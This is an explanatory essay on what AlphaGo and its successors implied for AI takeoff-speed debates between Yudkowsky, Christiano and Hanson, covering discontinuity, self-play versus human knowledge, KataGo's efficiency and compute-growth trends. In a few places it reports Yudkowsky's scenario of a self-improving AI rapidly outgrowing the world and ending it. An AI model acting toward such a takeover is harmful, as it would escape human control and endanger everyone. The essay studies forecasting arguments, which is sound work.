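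Go may be a poor guide to technologies that people expect to make money from. Many groups compete on those and have already made the easy improvements, so a newcomer has less room to leap ahead. Christiano added that big jumps usually happen on problems that don't matter much, which is also why so few people work on those problems.

A LessWrong commenter made the same argument. Another replied that very few groups were explicitly aiming at AGI either, and that DeepMind was by far the best funded of them, so the race to build AGI might look like Go if AGI was much closer than people thought. The second commenter found this pretty implausible, because it would require a jump in capability so sharp that nobody could detect it before someone had made it. It is even less plausible today, because several companies are competing to build AGI with far more money than DeepMind had in 2016.

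Even if AI as a whole is well funded, some approaches to it may not be. Yudkowsky suggested that the decisive system might come from a "weird outskirt" of the technology, where somebody could invest a billion dollars before anyone else had invested a hundred million. Christiano agreed that his own view predicts against this, but said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Both therefore accept that a sudden, large increase in spending can cause a jump. They disagree about whether an approach important enough to lead to AGI could stay neglected for so long.

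### Was progress smooth inside DeepMind?

Steady progress within a project can look like a jump to everyone outside it. Lecture slides from the University of Alberta list nothing from DeepMind between its December 2014 paper on predicting expert moves and the secret Fan Hui match ten months later, so any gradual progress in between would have reached the public all at once.

Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* asks whether playing strength also jumped within DeepMind, how many designs the company tried, and how good the second-best one was. If DeepMind discarded many designs, each a little better than the last, its internal progress would look fairly smooth. DeepMind's papers on AlphaGo give no dated history of discarded designs, so it is unknown whether this happened.

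The closest substitute is DeepMind's test of AlphaGo with parts switched off. A team that started at Crazy Stone's level and built the single-machine AlphaGo without its value network would have gained 487 Elo points. Adding the value network would have gained another 474. Each gain equals a little over two years of earlier progress, so the improvement would have come in two large steps rather than smoothly or all at once. The test only hints at the real history, because DeepMind may have added the parts in a different order and presumably tuned the program to work with all of them.

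Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts work on discontinuities, thought a system's progress during training was mostly beside the point. In a reply recorded in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, she said that by a discontinuity she usually means "one system doing much better than a previous system", not a sudden change while one system is training. By this definition, whether AlphaGo Zero was a discontinuity depends on how far ahead of earlier systems it was when DeepMind finished it, not on the fact that it needed only 36 hours of training to overtake the program that beat Lee.

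If progress inside a company is gradual, its staff can see a dangerous ability coming and slow down, even if the public can't see it coming. If progress jumps inside the company too, the staff get no warning either.

### Innovations and industries

Yudkowsky used AlphaGo to dispute Christiano's claim that a slightly worse AI will precede any extremely powerful one and will already have changed the world almost as much. AlphaGo, he said, contained only "a very small amount of innovation" compared with earlier AI, yet it broke the trend. He argued that a predecessor with 19 of the 20 key ideas need not have 95% of the ability. He gave the example of the Wright brothers, whose prototypes before their first aeroplane were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

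His other comparison was a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, and if it leads to 1.001, the reaction grows. After 10,000 generations,

$$0.999^{10000} \approx 0.000045, \qquad 1.001^{10000} \approx 22{,}000$$

In a nuclear chain reaction, a 0.2% difference in design can determine whether almost nothing happens or there is an explosion. Yudkowsky expects AI that improves itself to have a similar threshold. The blogger Scott Alexander, who summarized the debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), was not convinced. He could see nothing in AI that corresponds to neutrons dying out, so any AI that can consistently improve itself is already past the threshold in some sense. The important question is then how quickly it improves, which we can't learn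 from the chain reaction.

Christiano agreed that he and Yudkowsky differed over "innovation" and "industry". He argued that innovations sometimes jump, but they start out too crude to matter. By the time they are good enough to change the world, many people are working on them, each new idea makes less difference, and progress becomes predictable. For example, the Wright brothers' aeroplane needed much improvement before it was important. He thought deep learning was already turning into such an industry.

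The atomic bomb is a harder case for him, and he conceded that it was closer to Yudkowsky's picture than almost anything else. But he pointed out that even this jump took the Manhattan Project years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

Go supports Yudkowsky on the narrow point. DeepMind combined mostly familiar techniques and got a program far better than earlier ones, and the size of its team doesn't change that. But AlphaGo had little economic effect, so it also fits Christiano's description of an innovation that jumps before it matters. It is not an example of a technology jumping straight from useless to world-changing, which is what the two disagree about.

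Yudkowsky based that claim more on human evolution than on Go, citing how fairly small changes to an ape's brain eventually led to nuclear plants and spaceships. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting apes for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies will be trying to make their systems useful at every stage. But he accepted that takeoff would be extremely fast if AI's ability to improve AI grew the way AlphaZero's ability at games had.

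"Extremely fast" could still mean years. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who took part in the discussion, recalled Yudkowsky saying that AI might go from subhuman to superhuman in two hours, or in a couple of years if it was more like scaling up AlphaGo. She noted that a couple of years is basically what Christiano expects. So if AGI followed the same course as Go, its takeoff would be closer to the one Christiano expects than to the two-hour version.

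### Smooth curves drawn after the event

Yudkowsky was suspicious of measuring Go in stones, as he was more generally of trends identified in hindsight. "Trend lines permit anything", he said, and he predicted that even after a catastrophe someone could find a curve that had been on trend. He asked whether Christiano had argued before the match that AlphaGo would win because it was predictably on trend. Christiano said he would have to search his old comments on LessWrong.

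The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Alexander quotes, pointed out that Go programs relying on tree search alone had stagnated and still could not match human champions in 2021. If Elo ratings kept rising, it was because someone found a new method in time, and a straight line on a graph does not show that the next method was bound to arrive.

Steady progress on a measure can also have sudden effects. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. Both are the same amount of progress on the graph, so the graph would be no use to anyone who didn't know where the important threshold was.

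But hindsight can just as easily make steady progress look sudden. The answer to "Has a program beaten a professional?" changes from no to yes in a day, however gradually the programs improved. Choosing the measure in advance, as Grace did for Go, guards against both mistakes. There is no agreed measure of progress towards AGI, so Christiano offered to let Yudkowsky choose one. He was willing to predict gradual change in jobs, revenue, benchmark scores or anything else that Yudkowsky cared about and could measure.

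### Predictions that would separate the two views

Christiano thought Yudkowsky should not claim AlphaGo as a success for his way of thinking unless he could predict what would happen next. Christiano offered to bet on almost any quantity. Yudkowsky replied, "I don't think I know numbers." He expected the two views to differ mainly near the end. Before then, he would often extend the trend and make the same forecast as Christiano.

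Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree most clearly about the economy. World output now takes about 25 years to double. Christiano expects it to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, while Yudkowsky expects AI to end the world before anything like that happens. This is a factual question, but the answer may come too late to be useful. Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, so he was also less certain than he sounded in the debate.

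Yudkowsky did offer one earlier prediction, that the time AI takes to go from barely managing a narrow task to surpassing every human at it would keep shrinking, as he thought it had between chess and Go. Christiano also expected this to take years instead of the decades it had taken in both games, so a shorter time would not favour either of them. Yudkowsky preferred the idea of betting on many trends at once, because in 2015 he could not have said that the trend in Go would be the one to break. Listing the benchmarks in advance and counting how many jumped would have been a fair test, but they never settled the terms.

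In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed a possible test case: EfficientZero, a new program that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky said that this, if true, would falsify Christiano's view, because it was at the frontier of AI and DeepMind had put substantial effort into the same problem. He deliberately chose a case that the investment explanation didn't already cover. But he admitted he was struggling to work out how many frames MuZero, DeepMind's own program, would have needed. Without that number, there is no trend to compare EfficientZero with. It also matters how hard anyone had tried to make programs learn from so little play.

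Some of Christiano's own forecasts can now be checked. He guessed that Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing system, would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year in value and then double every year. Even starting from $10 million in 2021, that gives only $320 million in 2026, and AI coding tools now earn billions. He also expected competitors to reduce Nvidia's lead in AI chips, but Nvidia became the world's most valuable company for a time in 2024, which suggests that a leader can stay ahead even when a lot of money is at stake. Neither error shows that progress jumped, since revenue can grow much faster than Christiano expected and still grow smoothly.

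Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually agreed to bet on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky thought this somewhat more likely than Christiano did, and systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The result slightly favours Yudkowsky. Even if he had given it twice Christiano's probability, it would only double the odds that his view is the better guide. The bet also covered only how soon AI would reach gold, not how abruptly.

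## Did AlphaGo Zero show that simple general methods can replace accumulated human knowledge?

AlphaGo Zero showed that simple general methods can replace accumulated human knowledge in Go, where a computer that has the rules can generate all the practice it needs. The result is much weaker evidence about work whose rules nobody can write down. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about how far such results extend beyond Go, once during the Lee Sedol match and again after AlphaGo Zero. Over the next two years, other programmers built their own versions of AlphaGo Zero, which makes it possible to check some of the claims.

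### The disagreement of 2008

In a long exchange of blog posts in 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about what mainly drives AI progress. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into the architecture, or general design, of thinking could let one small team's AI outgrow everyone else's. Hanson thought architecture mattered much less than content, the huge stock of detailed knowledge and special-purpose tools that a capable system needs. If many firms build and share that stock, no single team gets far ahead. The dispute is about takeoff speed, but it also affects timelines, since a few insights might come soon while a mass of content takes a long time to build.

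In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson used the example of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools to help it build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It knew what the important tools would look like years before almost anyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as a few key ones. Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how quickly a competitor can turn its output into further improvements to itself. He thought this explained why human brains, unlike Engelbart, had taken over the world.

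Hanson restated his case in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011). He argued that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power, and that recent ones had come from combining many small contributions. He also cited Doug Lenat, whose Eurisko program Yudkowsky admired. Lenat had decided that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little, so he built Cyc, an enormous store of common-sense facts that people entered by hand. Hanson admitted that Cyc still did not learn fast.

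### The first round, in March 2016

During the Lee Sedol match, Yudkowsky wrote in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) that everything about AlphaGo fitted his side of the 2008 debate. He wrote that one company with a big insight had jumped far ahead of the others. As far as he knew, DeepMind had not worked with any company that sold Go programs, and it had started mostly from scratch, using Monte Carlo tree search but few of the refinements that had made the best earlier programs strong.

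Yudkowsky also recalled pointing out in 2008 that AI companies did not trade components with each other. Hanson had answered that this would change once AI got better. By 2016 AI was better, but companies still weren't trading components.

This is a fair point against Hanson, but DeepMind depended on other people's work more than the post suggests. It took its search method from computer Go, its network design from image recognition and many of its training examples from human games. It didn't need to buy any of these because other people had published them. Yudkowsky thought it notable that DeepMind was still ahead after publishing its methods, but its paper had been out for only six weeks when the match began.

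Hanson replied on his blog that AlphaGo was not unusual. A small, secretive team can often make a big improvement to one product. Nations grow much more steadily because their output combines the work of many teams, so no single innovation changes it much. Hanson thought a human-level AI would need a range of abilities more like a nation's than a product's, while a Go program's range is as narrow as that of ordinary software. He therefore still expected many firms to contribute to AGI, with none far ahead. He gave foom some chance but thought it had received too much attention.

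Hanson's comparison is based on the assumption that broad ability has to come from adding up narrow abilities. Yudkowsky disputed this because he thought one design could produce ability in many fields, as the human brain does and as DeepMind's Atari program had done on a small scale. Hanson asked people who believed AI was different to collect data on many software projects and show that some kinds of AI bring unusually large and general gains, something one Go program could not show.

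A reader of Hanson's blog mentioned Arimaa, a board game whose inventor designed it to be hard for computers. A program by David Wu, who later wrote KataGo, had beaten top human players at it in 2015, and Wu had published which changes produced the program's last 400 or so Elo points. A couple of changes had added about 80 points each, a few had added 25 to 35, and many others had added less, which is the pattern Hanson expected.

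### Yudkowsky's case in October 2017

After DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky returned to the argument in his post for MIRI. He emphasized that people had spent centuries working out tactics and *joseki*, the standard sequences of moves in the corners, and that AlphaGo Zero had used none of this knowledge and become stronger. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson's view, such stocks of knowledge were supposed to prevent rapid gains across many fields at once. Yudkowsky had said in their debate that "our accumulated skills are crap", and he thought AlphaGo Zero had proved him right.

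He was right that top-level play does not require human games, since AlphaGo Zero easily beat AlphaGo Master, which had learned from them. But human knowledge of board games was much better than "crap". Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero discovered the twelve most popular human chess openings by itself and played them often during training. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of AlphaZero, picked the same move as human professionals about 46% of the time, even though Go offers about 250 legal moves a turn.

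Much of Yudkowsky's point still holds after this correction. Accumulated knowledge, even if sound, doesn't protect its owners from a newcomer who can work it all out again in a few days.

Yudkowsky also argued that one laboratory getting so far ahead was evidence against the view that adapting AI to a new field takes many components from many companies. If that view were right, DeepMind should have needed those companies, but AlphaGo Zero was much simpler than a system built that way. He thought that if nobody else could build one, the reason was either Google's specialized chips, called TPUs, or DeepMind's skill in using ideas that were already public.

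The speed of the gain also impressed Yudkowsky. His original argument for foom relied on AI improving itself, but humans had made all the improvements to the Go programs. He concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". He said he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against its speed, because reality had turned out more extreme than his own position. By his account, the result surprised Hanson even more than it surprised him.

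Yudkowsky contrasted the centuries people took to learn Go with AlphaGo Zero's three days, which compares calendar time rather than amount of practice. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in that time, while a person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, found that their program needed orders of magnitude more games than a human professional to reach the same level. AlphaGo Zero learned quickly because many machines played at once, and it could learn as quickly in any field where practice can be generated as easily as in Go.

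Few fields are like that, and Yudkowsky conceded that Go is "a closed system allowing for self-play". He expected Hanson's side to argue that the real world contains facts an AI can't work out by practising against itself, and that people gathered these facts over centuries. He replied that humans learn slowly even without this obstacle, since they needed centuries for Go, where no such facts are missing. He added that people learn the facts from one another using their brains' general design, so a better design might absorb them faster. He proposed writing down the other side's assumption and watching for evidence against it.

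His answers are good reasons to think an AI could absorb what people already know, but weaker reasons to think it could quickly make new discoveries, because experiments take time to run and customers take time to respond. One reader of the debate suggested that a system like AlphaGo Zero might derive nuclear physics from the rules for subatomic particles, then chemistry from nuclear physics. Another replied that Go is easy to simulate, while people struggle to simulate even simple atoms.

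Christiano saw AlphaGo Zero as an example of his own idea for making AI safe. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, which he wrote the day after the announcement, describes calling a fast, weak system many times to reach a better judgement than a single call would give, then training the system to give that judgement directly. Tree search is the amplification step in AlphaGo Zero. Christiano hoped that letting a well-intentioned system "think longer" would make it more capable without changing its aims, though he warned that tree search towards a simple goal in the real world would not have this effect. A commenter pointed out that every game of Go eventually has a winner, which gives the training an outside check. A system that learns only from its own longer deliberation may have no such check.

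### Hanson's reply

Hanson accepted that an economy run on AI could grow faster than today's. His argument against drawing more from AlphaGo Zero went like this:

1. The question is whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. AI has often progressed quickly at narrow tasks, but its average progress over all tasks has been slow.
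2. Computer science already has many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. Sorting algorithms order lists far better than any person can, and linear regression, which relies on the still simpler tool of matrix inversion, makes superhuman predictions.
3. These tools have come nowhere near producing AGI. Programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, and their main difficulty is usually managing the complexity.
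4. In a complicated system, the overall architecture matters much less than a great deal of detail.
5. AlphaGo Zero is one more simple, general tool. Hanson had never claimed that people had already found them all, so finding another gives him little reason to change his mind.
6. If simple tools are not enough, a team that finds the last one will still lack most of what it needs, and it will not outgrow the world.

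Hanson admitted that nobody could easily prove either view wrong. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of strong, broad systems, of which the human brain is arguably the only example. According to notes of an April 2016 conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2016), a foundation that funds work on AI risk, he believed the brain consists of many modules with different structures, several of which may contribute to a single task. The more modules a system has, the less it gains from an improvement to any one of them.

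As one LessWrong commenter noticed, the comparison with sorting leaves out that earlier Go programs were complicated combinations of tools, most of which AlphaGo Zero replaced with a single learning method. Hanson's view gives little reason to expect complexity to disappear in this way. Hanson replied that he was treating AlphaGo Zero as the step from $N$ simple tools to $N+1$, and he did not agree that this tool gave a bigger advantage over a wider range of tasks than earlier ones had.

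He also used the analogy of a large terrorist attack, which is technically evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent. But every quiet day before it was slight evidence that they were becoming rarer, and over the whole period the evidence may cancel out.

Some invented numbers show what follows from this. Suppose powerful simple tools turn up at random, twice a decade on average if Yudkowsky is right and once a decade if Hanson is. Finding $k$ of them in a decade then multiplies the odds in favour of Yudkowsky by

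$$\frac{2^k e^{-2}}{1^k e^{-1}} = \frac{2^k}{e}$$

With one discovery this is 0.74, so a decade that produced only AlphaGo Zero would slightly favour Hanson. With three it is 2.9. One commenter counted AlphaGo Zero as a third or fourth data point, because neural networks had already transformed image recognition and learned to play Atari games. Hanson could answer that these are all uses of one tool and should count once. How much AlphaGo Zero should change your view therefore depends a lot on whether you treat deep learning as one discovery or several.

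### An estimate of centuries

In the same reply Hanson repeated an earlier estimate that, at past rates of progress, human-level AI might take centuries. It came from a blog post of 2012. Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, guessed that research on probability in AI, the area he knew best, had covered 5–10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. Other experienced researchers at the conference he was attending roughly agreed. At that pace the whole distance takes between

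$$\frac{20}{0.10} = 200 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{20}{0.05} = 400 \text{ years}$$

Until September 2017, he kept adding answers from experts he met. The answers ranged from under 1% for robots grasping objects to 20% for natural language. Specialists in constraint satisfaction, which includes problems like timetabling, said computers had passed humans twenty years earlier. Several later answers mentioned acceleration.

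The sample was small and informal. A 2016 survey of AI researchers also asked how far their fields had come, and applying the same method to all its responses gives 36 years.

Extending past progress in a straight line is also a problem because that progress occurred while computing power for AI grew about a thousandfold in twenty years. Hanson's collected answers average out to 372 years until human-level AI, and growth at that pace for that long would multiply computing power by about $10^{56}$, far more than physics allows. If progress depends on computing power, either human-level AI will come much sooner than the line implies or progress can't continue at past rates.

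Extrapolating from a steady pace of progress has already failed for language. An expert's answer in 2013 implied another 80 years of work at that pace, but language models can now do most of what the field was then trying to achieve.

### What evidence would each side accept?

A LessWrong reader asked Hanson and anyone who agreed with him what would convince them that AGI would go foom. One respondent who leaned towards Hanson's view named two things: a fairly confident scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, and a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. The respondent thought AlphaGo Zero might be part of such a record, but that one case was weak evidence.

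Another reader asked what would count as evidence against foom. One person, who already expected any foom to be much smaller than Yudkowsky feared, suggested it would count if researchers worked hard on neural networks that redesign themselves and got little improvement.

These tests need a way to measure complexity, and the readers did not agree on one. One reader complained that a neural network for images is more complex than linear regression, and AlphaGo Zero is more complex than that network. The term "more complex" is useless if it always describes what AI still lacks, whatever DeepMind has just built. Someone suggested measuring the size of the program.

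But a program is much larger if its size includes what it has learned. The last network from Leela Zero, another copy of AlphaGo Zero, has 47 million adjustable weights, while the method that set them fits in a short paper. If the weights count, a strong Go program contains a great deal of detailed content, as Lenat and Hanson would expect, but the machine produced that content itself. To me, the most important thing AlphaGo Zero adds to the 2008 debate is that a capable system may need a mass of content without needing an economy of human specialists to write it.

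Readers also disagreed about where general ability comes from. One argued that humans never evolved separate modules for physics, chemistry and computer science, so an AI that acquires general reasoning might become capable in all of them at once, with few useful products before then. Another replied that nobody thinks the brain has a chemistry module, but that the ability to do chemistry could come from combining many basic mental tools, just as someone can build a wardrobe with enough ordinary tools. AlphaGo Zero can't settle this disagreement because it needed only one kind of ability.

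### How long did DeepMind's lead last?

Public versions of AlphaGo Zero caught up with DeepMind's about half a year after it published the method. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, released the code for Leela Zero, an almost exact copy of AlphaGo Zero, on 25 October 2017, a week after DeepMind's announcement. Volunteers supplied the computing power, usually from more than 500 machines at a time. By April 2018, Leela Zero was the strongest publicly available Go program.

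Tian and Zitnick (2018) reported in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* on 2 May that Facebook's program, begun early that year, had beaten Leela Zero by 198 games to 2. It had also won all 14 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players, running on a single GPU with 50 seconds a move while the humans could take as long as they liked. Its final score against the professionals was 20–0, including five wins over Shin Jinseo, who was then ranked fifth.

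Both of Yudkowsky's explanations for DeepMind's lead were partly right. Facebook had no TPUs, so it needed 2,000 GPUs for its main training run, far more than most researchers could get. DeepMind's papers also omitted some important settings, such as the constant that controls how much the search explores, so Facebook had to find good values by experiment. But neither obstacle delayed Facebook for long.

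The half-year figure has limits. Tian and colleagues considered their program roughly comparable to the smaller of DeepMind's networks, not the larger one that trained for 40 days, and the programs never played each other. Companies also had private programs, such as Tencent's FineArt, which may have caught up earlier. The gap is longer if counted from AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui in October 2015, about two and a half years before ELF OpenGo. Most importantly, DeepMind had published its method, and a company that kept its method secret might hold a lead for longer than six months.

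The copies expose a tension in Yudkowsky's case. AlphaGo Zero's simplicity supports his claim that a good architecture can beat a mass of specialized knowledge, but it also made the program easy to copy. A reader of Hanson's blog had anticipated this in 2016, arguing that if AlphaGo designed houses instead of playing Go, DeepMind could not charge much for it, because customers could build their own version of the program cheaply.

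A simple method gives its inventor lasting power only if the inventor can use the lead before others catch up. In the scenario Hanson and Yudkowsky debated, an AI goes from knowing almost nothing to outdoing the rest of the world in a few weeks, so a lead of half a year would be more than enough. But DeepMind's lead in Go gave it no way to slow its competitors.

### What human knowledge still buys in Go

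*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, which also starts from random play and learns without human games. Wu added several improvements to DeepMind's method, some of which rely on knowledge of Go, and KataGo became slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the training compute.

| Program | Machines generating games | Duration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
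| AlphaZero (Go) | 5,000 TPUs | Several days | 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs | 13–14 days | 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo | About 27 GPUs | 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |

The AlphaZero total is not directly comparable with the others because TPUs and GPUs differ in speed. KataGo won 60–64% of its games in three 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo. Wu estimated that KataGo was at least ten times as efficient as Leela Zero.

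To find out where the saving came from, Wu repeated roughly the first two days of training, leaving out one improvement each time. The table shows how many times longer training took to reach the same strength without each improvement.

| Improvement | Factor | Relies on knowledge of Go? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching deeply on only some turns, so that more games fit into the same time | 1.37 | No |
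| Forcing the search to try unusual moves, then removing the bad ones from the training data | 1.25 | No |
| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | 1.60 | No |
| Also predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 | No |
| Also predicting the final score and who will own each point | 1.65 | Yes |
| Go-specific inputs and small shortcuts at the end of the game | 1.55 | Yes |

Together, the general improvements save a factor of about 3.6 and the Go-specific ones about 2.6, for a combined factor of 9.1. That leaves a factor of five or six unexplained. Wu suspected that several of the techniques became more useful later in training than his short tests could show, and that differences in engineering explained some of the rest.

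If the factor of 2.6 held for the full run, KataGo without its knowledge of Go would have needed about 3.6 GPU-years, still a twentieth of what ELF OpenGo used. Even 2.6 may overstate the contribution of human knowledge, because it includes the gain from predicting who will own each point. That prediction helps because a win or loss alone does not show which part of the board the network misjudged. Wu thought the same method would work wherever a result is made up of smaller results, so it is fairly general. Without it, knowledge of Go reduces the computation needed by a factor of only 1.55.

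Ladders, the zigzag chases across the board, show how such knowledge helps. Human beginners understand them after a few examples. Tian and colleagues tested ELF OpenGo on 100 ladder positions throughout training and found that it never fully mastered them, even with four times the usual search. They suspected that this type of network is badly suited to ladders and memorizes particular cases instead. Wu gave KataGo inputs that mark which stones a ladder can capture. ELF OpenGo still beat the professionals 20–0, so the missing knowledge was not decisive.

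KataGo's history fits Hanson's account of innovation better than AlphaGo Zero's does. No single change in Wu's table cut training compute by even a factor of two, and he took several of the ideas from other people, including one from Facebook's earlier program darkforest. But he added all the improvements to the same simple core of self-play, search and a neural network, and that core came from one laboratory.

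KataGo's training has since used more computing power than its knowledge of Go saved. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the first version trained for 513 GPU-days and later networks trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000, about 29 times as many.

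## What did AlphaGo Zero's computing power imply about timelines?

AlphaGo Zero's training run used far more computation than almost any before it, and it followed five years in which the computation used in the largest runs had grown about 300,000-fold. Some people concluded that AGI was closer than they had thought. Others concluded that AI had achieved rather little with so much computation, and that progress would slow once nobody could afford more. Growth in training compute did slow almost as soon as people noticed how fast it had been, but a lack of money wasn't the cause.

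### Four chips to play, thousands to train

Yudkowsky's post for MIRI began by noting that AlphaGo Zero "uses 4 TPUs", which was the hardware it played on. This is easy to mistake for the training hardware, and the blog post *AlphaGo Zero* wrongly described the program as "trained on just four" of the chips.

Silver and colleagues did not report how many machines generated the self-play games, but they gave enough numbers to work it out. In the three-day run, the program played 4.9 million games at about 0.4 seconds a move. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) assumed 211 moves per game. Three days is 259,200 seconds, so the run needed

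$$\frac{4{,}900{,}000 \times 211 \times 0.4}{259{,}200} \approx 1{,}600 \text{ machines}$$

or about 6,400 TPUs if each machine had four. A software engineer's analysis, *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), did a similar sum with one TPU per machine and got about 2,000, and reported that Aja Huang of DeepMind had confirmed this number. Even on the lower figure, four TPUs would have needed about four years to play those games.

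Training compute is usually measured as the total number of additions and multiplications, or floating-point operations (FLOP). Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) gave AlphaGo Zero's total as 1,860 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day, so this comes to about $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

DeepMind's description of the 40-day run allows a rough check. The network had 80 main layers, each applying 256 filters to the whole board, so evaluating one position took about $3.4 \times 10^{10}$ operations. The program played 29 million games and evaluated about 1,600 positions before each move. At 211 moves a game, that makes

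$$29{,}000{,}000 \times 211 \times 1{,}600 \times 3.4 \times 10^{10} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is twice Carey's figure, which is reasonably close for estimates of this kind. The same method implies that adjusting the network's weights took only about 0.2% of the total computation. Nearly all of it went into playing games to generate training data, whereas a language model starts with text that people have already written.

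*How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimated that the 40-day run cost $35 million at Google's public prices. That figure assumed four TPUs per machine, so it may be about three times too high. Carey thought Google's own costs were about a tenth of its public prices, and estimated that the whole project cost roughly $10 million, including preliminary runs.

### A 300,000-fold increase

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) estimated the training compute of 15 well-known systems that had used a lot of it for their time. They ranged from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that made deep learning popular, to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. Over that period, compute in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about tenfold each year. Doubling every two years, the traditional pace of improvement in computer chips, would have given only a sevenfold increase.

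OpenAI put AlexNet at 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero's 1,860 is about 320,000 times that, which is consistent with the 300,000-fold increase. An increase of that size is $\log_2 300{,}000 \approx 18.2$ doublings, or one every 3.4 months over the 61 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero.

A trend based on record-breaking systems can change a lot depending on which one is chosen as the end point. The table repeats the calculation with two other end points: Google's 2016 translation system, which OpenAI estimated at 79 petaflop/s-days, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

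| Last system counted | Growth since AlexNet | Doublings | Months since AlexNet | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's translation system, September 2016 | 14,000 times | 13.7 | 48 | 3.5 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 300,000 times | 18.2 | 61 | 3.4 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 600,000 times | 19.2 | 92 | 4.8 |

The translation system gives almost the same pace, so AlphaGo Zero did not create the fast trend by itself. But the translation figure is uncertain, because OpenAI multiplied it by about 32 to allow for the extra data behind the production version. Without that adjustment, the first row would show 5.5 months per doubling.

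AlphaGo Zero had a bigger effect on estimates of later growth. Between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, compute doubled only once in 31 months. If you leave out AlphaGo Zero and measure from the translation system instead, compute doubled about every eight months. Growth had slowed by either measure, but it seems nearly to have stopped if AlphaGo Zero is included.

### Two opposite readings

OpenAI wrote that more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance, at least in many existing areas of AI. If so, a tenfold increase each year should soon produce much more capable systems, and OpenAI thought it was worth preparing for "systems far outside today's capabilities". Greg Brockman, then its chief technology officer, used the trend to argue that AGI might plausibly come soon.

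In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Garfinkel argued that the same data could just as easily support the opposite conclusion. People already knew roughly what AI could do, so if they learned that it had taken far more computation than they had assumed, they should conclude that each increase in computation had achieved less. They should also expect the growth in computation to end sooner, because nobody can multiply spending by ten every year for long.

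Suppose AI made ten steps of progress in the five years between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, all of them due to computation. Someone who thought compute doubled every two years would count 2.5 doublings and credit each with four steps. Compute actually doubled about 18 times, so each doubling produced only about 0.55 of a step. If growth then fell back to one doubling every two years, the next five years would bring about 1.4 steps instead of ten.

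Garfinkel considered this roughly the default reading, because people in other fields usually see rapidly rising research costs as bad news. Drug companies, for example, worry that they spend exponentially more on research without finding new drugs any faster.

His argument is weaker if AlphaGo Zero used much more computation than the task required. KataGo later reached superhuman strength with a small fraction of that computation, so AlphaGo Zero used as much as it did partly because it came first. Progress also came from better algorithms, which would keep improving even after spending on computation stopped growing.

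Garfinkel described one way to defend the optimistic reading. It would depend on three claims: that AI needs some minimum amount of computation to match the human brain, that it will reach that amount before the growth in computation ends, and that it will need little else. The OpenAI data would then shorten estimates of when AGI will arrive, perhaps from ten years to five. He thought it very hard to make all three claims convincing. Even then, he wrote, the data would mostly shorten the estimates of people who already expected AGI soon, without leading many others to expect it.

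### How long could the growth last?

Carey, who like Garfinkel worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, calculated when the trend would become unaffordable. He took compute in the largest run as growing tenfold about every year, while the price of computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. By his arithmetic, the cost of the largest run was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, he got these limits:

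- A technology company might spend at most $20 billion on one run, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. The trend would reach that in roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years, or by early 2023.
- The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of national output, about the share it had once devoted to the Manhattan Project. The trend would reach that in five to six years.
- New hardware that made computation another thousand times cheaper would add three or four years, for a limit of about ten.

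When combining the two rates, Carey treated the years needed for a tenfold increase as the number of tenfold increases per year. Correcting this error moves the first two limits a few months earlier.

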